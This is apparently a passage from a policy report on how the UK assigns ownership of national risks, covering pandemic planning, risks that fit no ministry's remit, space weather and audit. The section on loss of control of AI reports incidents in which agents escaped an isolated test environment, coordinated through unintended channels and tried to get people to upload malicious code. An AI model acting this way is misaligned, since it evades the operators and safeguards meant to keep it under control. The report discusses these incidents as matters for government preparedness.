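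Preparations for leaving the European Union also took staff away from planning for other emergencies. By March 2019 the Secretariat had assigned 56 of its 94 full-time posts to preparing for a possible departure without a deal. Officials paused some work on pandemic influenza and postponed an exercise planned for 2019–20. Public Health England had started to update the 2012 national guidance on excess deaths, but the preparations for leaving displaced this work too.

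The diversion of staff weakens the case that central ownership would have solved the problem, because the Cabinet Office also lost staff. If it had owned the pandemic risk in 2019, it would have faced the same competing demand. The preparations for leaving the EU also trained staff in crisis work and left operations centres and committee structures that the government used for Covid-19. They began too late to explain why departments had not dealt with the lessons of 2007.

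Ministers' choices also weakened the system. They let the subcommittee lapse. Cameron and Letwin later told Hallett that preparations needed the prime minister's backing. Both were defending an arrangement they had run, but the loss of ministerial oversight just before a pandemic supports their point. The National Audit Office also found no evidence that the government had agreed beforehand how much harm from a pandemic it was willing to risk. Without that decision, a department could not easily tell how much preparation was enough, or justify the cost to the Treasury.

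Northern Ireland had no functioning government between January 2017 and January 2020, so civil servants could not start major reforms or plan spending beyond a year. Across the UK, health and social care were already working close to capacity, and high rates of conditions such as heart disease and diabetes made the population more vulnerable. Better coordination between departments could not have fixed these problems in a few years.

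Comparison with other countries suggests that Britain's way of assigning risks was probably not the main reason it focused on influenza, since many other governments did the same. The National Audit Office drew on a 2020 questionnaire that the Czech audit office sent to its European counterparts. In the 11 countries listed, including France, Italy, Denmark and Poland, plans for an influenza pandemic were common, but several countries had no plan for any other kind of pandemic. Spain and Portugal had issued plans for Ebola, and Estonia's pandemic plan was still a draft.

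The questionnaire results do not cover plans for schools or wages, or how well each country coped, so they cannot show whether a different owner would have prepared better for the wider effects. Comparing death rates does not settle the question either. South Korea had far fewer deaths than Britain in the first year of Covid-19, but it had also had a major hospital outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015. Its officials had recent experience of the kind of disease that British planners had treated as a small problem, and it is hard to separate the effect of that experience from that of how the government was organised.

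## Catastrophic risks that match no ministry's remit

The pandemic risk at least had an entry in the register and a lead ministry. Some other possible catastrophes lack one or both, such as loss of control of an advanced AI system, a global food shortage after something blocks sunlight, a long failure of several kinds of infrastructure, and several emergencies that happen at the same time.

The table compares their places in the public 2026 register and in the 2025 chronic risks analysis, which the UK Government says covers 26 medium to long-term risks in seven themes. "None named" means the government has not publicly named a lead, though it may have chosen one privately.

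| | Loss of control of AI | Food shortage after sunlight is blocked | Long failure of several infrastructures | Several emergencies at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 register | No entry; AI appears as something that worsens other risks | No entry; the closest is nuclear miscalculation abroad | Separate entries for power, water, gas and digital systems | No entry |
| 2025 chronic risks analysis | Part of a general entry on AI | No natural place, because the onset is sudden | Partly, under reliance on digital platforms | No natural place |
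| Assessment | AI Security Institute studies it | None named | Each sector's department | Each risk's owner, for its own links |
| Prevention, preparation and response | Cabinet Office, with response plans unfinished | Environment department, for food supply | Each sector's department, with Cabinet Office coordination | Cabinet Office, for the response |
| Recovery | None named | None named | Each sector's department | None named for the combination |
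| Part with no clear lead | Effects beyond cyber security | The shortage as a whole | Making plans fit together for weeks or months | Preparing for the combination |

### What a missing entry can mean

A risk may be missing from the public register because it is secret. The Cabinet Office's online entry *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories* omits the risk's position on the matrix because that position is classified. A note adds that there is a separate scenario for a nuclear attack. Without the note, a reader might conclude that officials had never considered a nuclear attack.

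Secrecy can also affect reports outside the register. Murray's *Government accused of 'suppressing' report warning of catastrophic climate risks* relays a claim by The Times that the government cut references to the collapse of the food system and even nuclear war from an official report on ecosystem collapse before publishing it. The newspaper said it had seen a fuller version. If that is right, officials had considered both dangers and chosen not to discuss them in public.

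Officials may also have merged the risk into another entry. Merging makes sense when the cause makes little difference to the response, since a hospital without electricity needs a generator whether a storm or a saboteur cut the line. It works less well when the cause determines what responders should do or which of them should lead.

Some risks may be too unlikely to qualify. The 2019 rules generally required accidents and natural hazards to have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a given year. Asteroids a kilometre wide hit the Earth roughly once every 500,000 years, so they would not qualify. The largest volcanic eruptions would probably qualify, because geologists think they happen at least once every few tens of thousands of years.

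A missing owner becomes the more likely explanation for a risk's absence from a national risk register if the danger is not too improbable, the government discusses it openly, no other entry has a suitable scenario, and ministers do not name anyone when Parliament asks who is coordinating preparations. In early 2026, loss of control of AI came close to meeting all four conditions.

### Loss of control of advanced AI

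In AI misuse, a person directs a system to do harm, for example by having it write malicious software. In an accident, a system makes a mistake in its assigned job, such as recommending the wrong dose of a drug. In a loss of control, an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend, and they cannot readily stop or correct it.

Misuse of AI fits the existing division of work fairly well, because the lead department depends on the type of harm. If terrorists used AI to help make a pathogen and then released it, the Home Office would generally lead the response, as it would for any deliberate release. It also works on criminal misuse with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Accidents can be divided the same way, with the health department dealing with faulty medical software and the transport department with faulty vehicles, but loss of control belongs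 to no particular sector.

In the February 2026 answer in which he pointed to AI's place among the chronic risks, Jarvis also said that the technology department had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. The chronic risks analysis has an entry on the "use and capability" of AI, which is a reasonable place for slow changes such as growing dependence on automated systems. But a loss of control could begin suddenly and need an emergency response within hours, which would make it an acute risk.

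In March, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the technology department, answered a question about how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control over AI. He described the AI Security Institute's research into whether models could evade human control and whether they tend to act against their operators' wishes. He also mentioned a fund of up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. This work aims to understand and prevent loss of control, but he named no mechanism for coordinating departments if prevention failed.

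Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and broke up the technology department within days. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office. The culture department took over telecoms and online safety, and the business department took over science and innovation. Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham had scattered technology policy across government, but the changes brought AI strategy and the main experts on loss of control of AI together in the Cabinet Office.

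On 7 September, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had already done things their operators did not intend. The incidents happened over the summer at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute itself. In one, an agent exploited an unknown software flaw to escape from an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels nobody had meant them to have. Some tried to get real people to do things for them, such as upload malicious code.

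All of this happened in testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced. Narayan said that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, and that every affected organisation had met its own country's cyber security standards. If both statements are true, those standards require less than good practice does, and someone needs to close that gap.

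The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were looking at what that response should be. It warned that a major incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers would also consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover loss of control, and finding ways to identify and report near misses.

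Political responsibility has become much clearer. Narayan, now the minister for AI, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that he had a seat at the cabinet table. On 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. The Cabinet Office is now responsible for the strategy, the AI Security Institute supplies technical evidence, the National Cyber Security Centre gives security advice, and the Home Office deals with criminals and terrorists who use AI.

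As of December 2026, loss of control is therefore only partly an orphaned risk. The prime minister has taken charge of the policy, and the Cabinet Office would lead if an incident became a whole-system emergency. But the risk still has no public scenario or score and no named lead for recovery, and it is unclear who would lead on a serious incident that was not yet a national catastrophe.

Much of the new work also treats loss of control as a cyber security problem. This approach suits an agent that breaks into computers, but it may be less suited to one that persuades people to do things or makes damaging trades through accounts it is allowed to use. Responders may not know at first whether a person or an AI system is behind an attack, so they will need a lead who can act before the cause is clear.

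Australia is examining similar questions after an incident that affected its government's systems. OpenAI had told the government that one of its non-public models caused a cyber incident through "mis-aligned activity" during an internet research task. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet is leading a rapid review under *Terms of Reference* it published on 24 September 2026. The review also involves the official who coordinates national cyber security, the signals intelligence agency, the AI safety institute, and Services Australia, which delivers welfare payments.

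The review will consider who should do what in an AI incident, and when officials should pass it to someone more senior. It will also cover what AI companies must report, whether the law deters such incidents, and how departments can make their networks safer. The government is asking about roles after an incident has already happened, which suggests they were unclear beforehand. It gave the review to the prime minister's department, so it did not have to find a ministry to host it. The review is limited to cyber incidents, however, so it may not settle who would handle a loss of control that caused harm in some other way.

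### A food shortage after sunlight is blocked

Soot from cities set on fire in a nuclear war could rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight for years. In this nuclear winter, temperatures would drop, growing seasons would shorten and harvests would fail far from the war. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than two billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Other modellers expect much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere, so these estimates are disputed.

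A very large volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact could have a similar effect, and RAND (2024) assessed both, along with nuclear war, in a report that US law required. The smaller eruption of Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, in 1815 led to failed harvests in Europe and North America the following year. In a 2022 article in *Nature*, Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani put the chance of another eruption on that scale at one in six this century. That is about 0.9 percent in any five years, which would fall in the second-lowest of the register's five likelihood bands. Low likelihood is therefore a poor reason for leaving out every such scenario.

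The closest entry in the register concerns a nuclear war between other countries. In the Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, one state launches a nuclear strike because it wrongly believes another is about to attack. The matrix in the UK Government's 2026 guide gives this risk a likelihood of 1 to 5 percent and an impact of 4 out of 5, compared with 5 for a national power outage. Several years of failed harvests around the world would presumably score at least as high as a power cut, so the scenario probably covers a more limited war or leaves out most of the effect on food.

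In ordinary times, the environment department is responsible for the food supply. It works with farmers, processors and supermarkets, and would be the obvious lead in a shortage caused by drought or disease in one part of the world, when Britain could buy more food elsewhere. If harvests failed everywhere, exporting countries might keep what they had, and money would be much less useful.

The necessary decisions would then go well beyond the department's normal work. Someone would have to negotiate with exporting countries, decide how to ration food, and perhaps divert grain from livestock to people. Farmers would need seed for crops that tolerate cold and dim light. The Foreign Office, the Treasury, the health department and local councils would all be involved. A plan would exist before the disaster only if one of them proposed it, and no industry or profession is pressing any of them to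 do so.

The government may have relevant plans that are secret. The restricted assessment includes nuclear attack, and the government is updating its "War Books", the classified plans for a national crisis. The Cabinet Office says officials last updated them in 2004. The plans may well cover food during an attack on the country, but they may not cover a case where the country is not hit and cannot import enough food.

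### A long failure of several infrastructures

Almost every part of this risk has an entry in the 2026 register and an owner. The register covers power, gas, water, data centres and digital systems separately, and notes that a failure in one can cause failures in others. In a national power outage, according to the UK Government's guide, water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications would rapidly fail too. The energy department leads on restoring power.

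These systems depend on one another to recover. Engineers restarting a power network have to communicate, but telephone masts have only limited backup power. Generators keep some sites running until the fuel runs out, and fuel deliveries depend on working pumps and payment systems. Each department could plan well for its own sector while assuming that the other sectors still work.

Such assumptions may cause departments fewer problems if the failure is short. The guide mentions power cuts of several days, which hospitals and water companies can prepare for with generators and stored fuel. Water failures can last weeks or months, and the guide says the usual response may then be overwhelmed and people might be moved to areas that still have water. An evacuation would need transport, housing, schools and medical care, so a problem that began with the environment department would soon involve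 most of the government.

The effects of the newer digital entries could last just as long. Infosecurity Magazine reported that recovery from an attack on a data centre might take days or weeks, but that restoring the information could take years. A cyber attack that stopped a water company controlling its equipment could cause several months of disruption. A wider digital outage could shut down communications, emergency services, transport, border control, finance and broadcasting. Officials rate its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic, which suggests that they are unsure how far the damage would spread.

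Merging this risk into its component entries is reasonable for deciding who repairs what, but it does not address how long the country could manage if repairs in one sector had to wait for repairs in another. The Cabinet Office would coordinate the response, but a joint scenario lasting weeks or months has no public owner. Without one, departments have no obvious point at which to discover that their plans depend on each other.

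### Several emergencies at once

Emergencies can coincide because they have a common cause, because one sets off another, because an enemy times them that way, or by bad luck. A hostile state could attack the power grid, undersea cables and energy pipelines while spreading false information. A pandemic could leave too few staff to deal with a flood.

The register scores risks individually, so a combination of risks has no score. The guide counts 87 standalone risks and 8 "linked scenarios", but the linked scenarios seem to be variants of one risk, such as flooding from rivers, the sea and surface water, rather than different emergencies that happen together.

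A good practical reason for this is that 95 entries make 4,465 possible pairs, too many for officials to write a useful scenario for each. The two emergencies in most pairs are also very unlikely to happen at the same time. If two unrelated emergencies each have a 10 percent chance of happening in the next five years, and each lasts a month, the chance that they overlap is about 0.03 percent, or 1 in 3,000.

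The chance that some pair will overlap is much higher. Twenty such emergencies form 190 pairs, and the chance of at least one overlap in five years is roughly 6 percent. A government that considers pairs one at a time could therefore dismiss all of them as remote, even though it should expect to face an overlap sooner or later. The 6 percent figure assumes that the emergencies are independent, but common causes and deliberate attacks make overlaps more likely.

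Planners can work out what several emergencies would require at the same time, such as soldiers, ambulances, generators or the attention of senior ministers, without predicting which two emergencies will coincide. They can then check whether two departments are counting on the same resources. This requires access to every plan, but a lead department sees mainly its own and has little reason to tell colleagues that it intends to use their reserves.

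Some bodies do consider combinations of risks within their own areas. UKHSA's 2026 health risk assessment includes "combined events" as a theme. The 2026 guide advises businesses to check whether their emergency plans would work if, for example, power and water failed together. In 2027 the government will hold its largest home defence exercise in decades, rehearsing over several days for hybrid attacks, which mix methods such as sabotage and cyber attacks. The exercise should test how departments cope with simultaneous pressure from an enemy. Emergencies that coincide without an enemy causing them, such as a heatwave during a pandemic, have no comparable sponsor.

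### How severe space weather gained a place

Severe space weather is far from any ministry's daily work, yet it has been on the register for more than a decade. In *Solar Events*, a written answer on behalf of the Cabinet Office, Anderson (2025) dated its first public entry to 2012 and attributed it to lessons from the Icelandic eruptions of 2010, which had shown the consequences of leaving volcanic ash off the list. Officials had already added space weather to the restricted assessment in 2011, according to SpaceRef's copy of the *UK Government Space Weather Preparedness Strategy* (2015).

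The 2010 volcanic eruptions seem to have made officials more willing to take solar storms seriously as a rare natural event that could disable modern technology, and the science was already available. In 1859 the Carrington event, the largest solar storm on record, disrupted telegraphs. In 1989 a smaller storm cut off electricity to six million people in Canada for nine hours. These storms gave scientists something to measure, so they could write a scenario with numbers in it.

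The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) describes the current scenario as one or two weeks of extreme solar activity, including at least one event about as large as the Carrington event. This could disrupt air travel for weeks and damage transformers badly enough to leave some local areas without power for months. In 2022, the Met Office estimated the cost to the UK at about £9 billion. In 2025, the government put the likelihood at 5 to 25 percent over five years.

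Finding a permanent owner for the work on space weather has been harder. The Cabinet Office handed responsibility to the business department in 2015. By 2023 the energy department was coordinating the work with the equivalent of half a full-time member of staff, although nobody had formally made it the overall lead. The technology department took over during 2025, formally in December, and increased the staffing to two full-time equivalents. Seven months later the government announced that it would break up that department too. The announcement did not name a new coordinator.

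These moves did practical damage. The National Audit Office found no evidence that the steering group met between December 2024 and November 2025, although it was supposed to meet at least quarterly. The energy department had already struggled to get senior officials to attend. When it asked other departments for their response plans in 2023 and 2024, few replied. Some told the auditors that they had other priorities, too few resources or a poor understanding of the risk.

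One part of the risk still has no owner. Particles from the sun can damage the tiny components in digital equipment, and smaller chips are probably more vulnerable. The energy department began looking for a team to take responsibility for this in August 2023, but by March 2026 neither it nor the technology department had found a policy team willing to assess the problem and plan for it.

This is unusually direct evidence of a risk without an owner. Officials knew about the danger and a coordinator was trying to assign it, yet no team owned it for more than two and a half years. The evidence does not show why each team declined. The science is uncertain, and a team without electronics specialists might sincerely have thought it was the wrong team for the job.

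Forecasting, which the Met Office clearly owns, did much better. The budget of the Met Office's space weather centre rose from £3.7 million in 2024–25 to £6.7 million the next year, and should average £11.2 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. The UK has also committed about £300 million to Vigil, a European satellite that will monitor the sun. Forecasting had an organisation to ask for money, though that may not explain the whole contrast, because forecasting is also a better-defined job than protecting every vulnerable chip.

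### How interference in democratic processes gained a place

The entry on interference, new in July 2026, covers attacks on election infrastructure, a worsening online information space, intimidation of candidates or voters, leaks of hacked information, and foreign involvement in any of these. The risk cuts across departments, with the housing and local government ministry responsible for election law, the Home Office for threats from foreign states, and the culture department, since July, for online disinformation.

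The Cabinet Office noted that the new entry came a week after an announcement of tougher checks on company donations and a cap on donations from overseas. This shows that ministers were already interested, but it doesn't explain why officials added the risk in that edition. No public account of their reasoning compares with Anderson's explanation for space weather.

Several things helped this risk get an entry. It had already happened in various forms, so nobody had to argue from theory. In 2021, for example, hackers broke into the Electoral Commission's systems, and the government later blamed attackers linked to the Chinese state. The work also had an organiser before the risk had an entry, because since 2022 the Defending Democracy Taskforce had brought together departments, intelligence agencies and the police under the security minister. And politicians have an obvious personal interest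 in safe elections, which they may not have in the electronics of a railway signal.

These advantages are a plausible but undocumented explanation. The Cabinet Office's announcement did not name a lead department for the new entry, and the public list of leads is three years older than the announcement.

Most of the other additions in 2026 were easier to add because each resembles one ministry's ordinary work. The justice ministry runs much of the criminal justice system, the energy department oversees the gas network, the environment department deals with water companies, and the Home Office deals with the police. Officials also removed the entry on disruption to Russian gas supplies because Britain now depends on them less, so the removal of an entry doesn't always mean that the risk has been neglected.

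Loss of control of AI now has some of the advantages that interference had: recorded incidents, a minister and a committee. Narayan reported the incidents to Parliament nearly two months after the 2026 register came out, so the next edition will be a fairer test of whether officials are willing to list the risk. The eruption of Tambora is historical evidence for the risk of a food shortage after blocked sunlight, but that risk has no task force, and no minister has publicly taken responsibility for it.

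## What the centre can require of departments

The Cabinet Office can name a lead department for a risk, but it cannot order that department to prepare well, and it has even less power over the departments that should help. Paddy McGuinness was responsible for resilience at the centre as deputy national security adviser from 2014 to 2018. In July he told the National Resilience Committee (2026) that he had only three powers. He could call a meeting that people had to attend, he could talk to the Treasury and "mess with their money", and he could get the prime minister to reprimand a secretary of state.

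Two of these powers belonged to others. The Treasury controls spending, and the prime minister appoints and dismisses ministers, so McGuinness could put pressure on a department only if one of them was willing to act. That might be enough for a few serious failures a year, but it is a poor way to check ordinary preparations for dozens of risks, because no prime minister has time to ask whether every ministry has enough generator fuel.

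McGuinness was in the post when Exercise Cygnus exposed gaps in pandemic plans. About two years after he left, reviewers found most of the continuity plans they examined inadequate. It is unclear whether he used his powers to get such plans improved, but the existence of those powers did not ensure that departments had good plans.

### Meetings, arbitration and committees

The energy department learned the value of being able to make people attend a meeting when it coordinated the work on space weather without that power. The Cabinet Office has more authority, but how much depends on who makes the request. By March 2023 it had separated long-term resilience from immediate crisis work and appointed a resilience director. In evidence for the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *UK Resilience* (2023), Lord Harris of Haringey, who chaired the National Preparedness Commission,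 praised the director but doubted that her position was strong enough. She reported to two people and had to persuade directors-general in other departments, who outranked her.

In 2021 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat also arbitrated when departments disagreed about a shared risk. Arbitration can settle an open dispute, such as which of two departments should pay for a stockpile, but it does not help if each believes its own plan is complete and neither has noticed a problem. Defence officials told the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning about an exercise they had run on the combined effects of Covid-19 and Brexit. The exercise suggested that departments were planning in isolation, without understanding which of them would need support from the others.

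Former officials disagree about whether more committees would help. Ed de Minckwitz told the National Resilience Committee that committees, however inefficient, create a secretariat and a programme of work. They also force senior ministers to consider resilience when the latest crisis would otherwise absorb them, he said. He suggested that ministers from each department meet twice a year with the Treasury present. McGuinness replied that it was hard enough to make the National Security Council's existing structure work. He thought extra committees would look good on an organisation chart while people did the real work elsewhere.

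Baroness Neville-Jones saw little difference between these positions, because she thought the choice of people mattered more than the design. She and Harris praised Sir Oliver Letwin as a minister who had got things done. Letwin left the government in July 2016, and the ministerial subcommittee he had run met for the last time seven months later. The subcommittee's loss before Covid-19 supports de Minckwitz's view that committees are useful, but it also supports McGuinness's view, because a committee is easy to abandon once senior people lose interest.

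### Money and rules

Taking money from a department is an awkward way to punish it for being unprepared, since the loss may leave it even less prepared. The Treasury can also unintentionally discourage preparation. Sian Jones, a director at the National Audit Office, told the National Resilience Committee (2026) in March that the auditors had long questioned whether departments had any incentive to plan beyond the Treasury's spending cycle. She gave the example of public buildings, where years of inconsistent investment had left a maintenance backlog of £49 billion. The Treasury has started to give some departments, including health and defence, ten-year plans.

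The government has made funding depend on outside checks before. A National Audit Office press notice on major projects described arrangements under which a department seeking approval for a project also had to have it reviewed by staff from a pool supplied by all departments. The Treasury could attach a similar condition to money for emergency preparations. However, a project needs approval at definite points, whereas a department can leave an old emergency plan untouched for years without asking for money.

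Departments must also follow HM Treasury's *The Orange Book*, the government's standard for managing risk, or explain why they have not. Its principles can apply across departments as well as within them. The explanations are meant to let outsiders hold leaders to account, but that works only if somebody reads and challenges the explanations.

In 2021 the Lords committee found that no formal mechanism made departments work together on risks that crossed their boundaries. The Secretariat could encourage but not compel them to plan jointly, and nobody formally audited their preparations for the risks in the national assessment. Roger Hargreaves, the Secretariat's director at the time, described its approach as "carrot rather than stick" and told the committee that this light touch needed improvement. Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government, a think tank, doubted that the Secretariat had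 the authority to act as an auditor.

According to Professional Security's *Government criticised for risk approach*, the Commons Public Accounts Committee similarly found after the pandemic that nobody in government had the job of forming an overall view of whole-system risks, making sure every department was ready for them, and prompting those that were not.

A legal duty might help, but departments do not always obey requirements. Hargreaves told the Lords that it was easier to make the operators of critical infrastructure behave in a resilient way because they had either a legal obligation or direct government support. In 2018 the government told departments that they "shall" meet a set of minimum cyber security standards. Five years later Rois Ni Thuama of Red Sift, a cyber security company, told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that only 38 percent of 371 government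 internet domains complied with the one standard she had looked at. Her company had a commercial interest in the subject, but the standard was public-facing and outsiders could check compliance.

An order to departments also achieves little if the centre cannot tell which of them have carried it out. MPs quoted by Computer Weekly called it unacceptable that the centre did not know how many outdated IT systems there were, and so could not manage the risk from them. In September, Poireault (2026) reported in *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit* that the government was moving away from mandatory cyber controls after a critical audit of its 2022 strategy.

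### What auditors have found since 2021

For its 2023 guide on managing risks, the National Audit Office drew on its past reports, its own specialists, and interviews with people in government, industry and academia. The guide repeats an observation from a June 2021 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, that no mechanism across government ensures that anyone checks the quality of risk plans. It is therefore not fresh evidence that the gap still existed in 2023. The guide is more useful on shared risks, where it advises departments to map how their risks depend on one another, share good data, settle who is accountable, and agree when to refer a risk to someone more senior.

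In her evidence to the National Resilience Committee, Jones said leadership of the whole system was often "quite patchy". She saw real benefit in making one department accountable for each risk, but thought it was hard to coordinate planning among everyone below it. For example, the environment department delegates flooding to the Environment Agency, which relies on local and regional responders, and things can "slip through the cracks". Her colleague Mfon Akpan nevertheless thought the government dealt with flooding very well and struggled more with novel risks. Frequent floods give these bodies practice at working together, which they don't get for a danger that has never occurred.

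The National Audit Office's *Risk management in government*, published on 18 November 2026, examined how capable public bodies across central government were at managing risk, whether their leaders and culture supported it, and how far it influenced their decisions. It found that many had improved their risk management, but mostly in tools, frameworks and processes. Public bodies still varied significantly in how well they managed risks that crossed organisational boundaries.

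This audit covered fraud, staffing problems and failing projects as well as emergencies, so it does not show how many departments are ready for a pandemic or a power cut. But the main problem it found has persisted through fifteen years of work on procedures. The National Audit Office (2011) had already found that most departments had a well-developed process for managing risk but were less consistent in using it to make decisions.

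### Why departments should not check only themselves

De Minckwitz warned the National Resilience Committee against letting departments "mark their own homework". He wanted the Cabinet Office to test departments' assumptions regularly. Even so, the Expectations Set of November 2026 relies on departments to assess themselves.

The National Audit Office published a self-assessment form to go with its 2023 guide. Officials mark how far they agree with statements, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", including one that their scenario exercises and stress tests "are well planned and executed". This is a reasonable way to start a discussion inside a department, but the people filling in the form may have planned the exercises themselves, which gives them an obvious reason to rate them generously. Even honest officials will tend to share the assumptions behind their own plan, so they are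 badly placed to notice what it leaves out.

Self-assessment is even less reliable for a shared risk. Every department can truthfully report that its own plan is sound, and the country can still be unprepared because the plans do not fit together.

Many companies manage risk through three lines of defence. The people who own a risk manage it, specialists elsewhere in the company oversee them, and independent auditors check both. James Ginns of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in 2023 that the government's resilience framework lacked this structure. For a new pathogen, he wanted someone with enough power to be effective, from outside the owner's department, to oversee the owner's work. Independent experts accountable to Parliament would scrutinise both.

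Parliament has done little of this scrutiny itself. The Lords committee of 2021 admitted that Parliament had been too passive. Charlotte Pickles, a witness, told the committee that the last parliamentary report on the risk of a pandemic was more than a decade old. She also doubted that Commons select committees could overcome the divisions between departments, since most of them cover a single department.

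To assure preparations for a shared risk, reviewers need to read the departments' plans side by side. They should check that all the plans assume the same scenario and timings. Where one department relies on another, they should ask whether the second department knows and has agreed. They should also find out whether two plans count on the same people or equipment, and who would decide which plan gets them. Such overlaps are probably common. McGuinness told the National Resilience Committee that Britain has excellent armed forces, intelligence services and emergency services but not many of them, and tends to call on them every time.

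Reviewers can make these comparisons only if there is a scenario to plan for. There is no public scenario for loss of control of AI, so even a powerful auditor would first have to ask somebody to write one.

### One scenario and three supporting departments

Suppose a national power outage lasts five days and the energy department leads. An auditor visiting three supporting departments might ask them the following questions.

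| Subject | Health department (hospitals) | Environment department (water) | Education department (schools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own sector | How long can each hospital run on the fuel it stores? | Which pumping stations have generators, and where would the taps run dry first? | Which schools could open without power, and who would decide? |
| Help it expects | Who has agreed to deliver more fuel? | Who has agreed to deliver more fuel? | Who will get fuel and water to the schools that stay open? |
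| Help others expect from it | Can hospitals take patients from care homes that have lost power? | How much warning will hospitals get before their water stops? | Which schools will look after the children of nurses and engineers? |
| Evidence | When did each hospital last run on its generators alone? | When did water companies last practise working without mains power? | When did schools last practise contacting parents without mobile phones? |

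The auditor learns most by comparing the answers. For example, fuel companies might be able to make 100 emergency deliveries a day during the outage. The health department might plan on 60 for hospitals, the environment department on 50 for water, and the education department on 10 for schools. Each plan looks sound on its own, but together they need 120 deliveries a day, 20 more than the companies can make.

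The timings in the plans may not match either. If hospitals expect mains water throughout, but water companies expect the pressure to fail in some towns on the second day, hospitals in those towns will need tankers that nobody has arranged. If most schools close, some of the nurses and engineers the other two plans rely on will be at home with their children.

The auditor would then ask the energy department and the Cabinet Office who would choose which deliveries to cancel, and whether the other departments would accept the choice. The health department would want hospitals to come first. But a hospital also needs water, so it might be better off if one of its fuel deliveries went to the local pumping station. An official who had seen only the hospital plan would be unlikely to suggest this.

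These figures are invented, but real infrastructure has similar links. Professor Jim Hall told the 2021 Lords committee about tests of the electricity system in which 40 percent of the failures caused other infrastructure to fail. He said other work had found that 15 percent of homes were at risk from flooding, but 60 percent depended on infrastructure that was at risk. A department that counted only flooded homes would badly underestimate how many people needed help.

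### Paper plans and exercises

Critics of audit object that it rewards paperwork. An auditor can easily confirm that a plan exists, is recently dated and covers the required headings, but cannot easily tell whether it would work, so departments will put their effort into the document. The National Audit Office's findings of 2011 and 2026 give this objection some support, since departments improved their processes more than their decisions. There may never have been a national plan for SARS. If there was none, an auditor who asked to see it would have found that out, but the same auditor might have been satisfied with a well-written plan that nobody could carry out.

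De Minckwitz thought better measurement would help. He told the National Resilience Committee that a minister can simply note a risk, and that it is hard to show afterwards whether anyone acted on it. With regular measurements, others could compare a department's current position with its earlier one. He declared that his employer sells risk governance systems to the government, so he had an interest in this answer. Measurement can also become more paperwork if departments work to improve the number rather than their preparation.

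Exercises test what people can do. Elisabeth Braw of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that armed forces exercise constantly because they cannot find the gaps in a plan by rereading it. She thought many companies would take part in government exercises for free. In a power outage exercise, officials could ask a hospital to order fuel without using the internet or mobile phones, and time how long it took.

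Witnesses told the 2021 Lords committee that an exercise should be hard enough to make the plan fail, and that ministers and senior officials should take part in person. The committee also wanted some exercises to include a "red team", a group that attacks the plan and its assumptions.

Exercises test only the scenario that the organisers choose, which is why Exercise Cygnus showed so little about school closures and wage support. Participants also tend to identify lessons without acting on them. Dr Karen Reddin told the committee that this happens because the organisations have competing priorities afterwards. The committee recommended that the government publish the lessons from each exercise and check progress after one, two and five years. Auditors are well suited to this checking, because it is much easier to check whether a department has fixed a known fault than to judge a whole plan.

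Deborah Higgins told the committee that people must be able to make mistakes in an exercise without fear of failure. If the Treasury or the prime minister punished departments for the faults exposed, officials would have a good reason to choose easy exercises. It would be safer for the centre to judge a department by how many of those faults it later fixed.

The next independent check on a single national risk will be a National Audit Office report on preparedness for the early stages of future pandemics. The office's *Cross-government* page lists it as due in spring 2027.

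## How other countries assign responsibility

A British lead department usually assesses a risk, prepares for it and leads the response, but other governments divide these jobs differently. New Zealand often gives the long-term work on a risk to one agency and the crisis response to another. In Norway, every public body stays responsible for its usual work in any emergency. Finland plans around the functions society depends on, and the Netherlands has a network of research institutes assess its risks. The United States assigns federal agencies to industries, and in 2022 it passed a law on threats to civilisation as a whole.

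| Country | Who can add a national risk | Who handles the wider effects | Who leads if no body fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | The prime minister's department, with advice from agencies | A coordinating agency for each risk | Senior officials agree on a lead |
| Norway | The civil protection directorate, for its national scenarios | Each ministry, for its own sector | The justice ministry, by default |
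| Finland | The interior ministry, working with the others | The ministries responsible for each vital function | The government decides which ministry is competent |
| Netherlands | The national security coordinator, advised by outside analysts | Each ministry | A crisis committee of ministers |
| United States | The homeland security secretary, for the 2022 law's assessment | An agency for each infrastructure sector | The president, who often calls on FEMA |

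### One agency for the risk and another for the crisis

New Zealand had four overlapping roles for agencies that dealt with national risks until its cabinet reduced them to two in September 2025, according to the *National Resilience System Handbook* (DPMC, 2026). A strategic coordination agency leads the long-term work on a risk. It watches for changes in the risk, looks for ways to prevent or reduce the harm, and brings together the other relevant agencies. A lead agency prepares for and manages the response to an emergency. DPMC, the prime minister's department, assigns both roles after consulting the agencies.

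For earthquakes, the Ministry of Cities, Environment, Regions and Transport coordinates the long-term work, and the National Emergency Management Agency leads the response. This division makes sense because stronger buildings and better land-use planning save lives over decades, while rescues take days and need different skills. For pandemics, the health ministry has both roles, as its British counterpart did before Covid-19.

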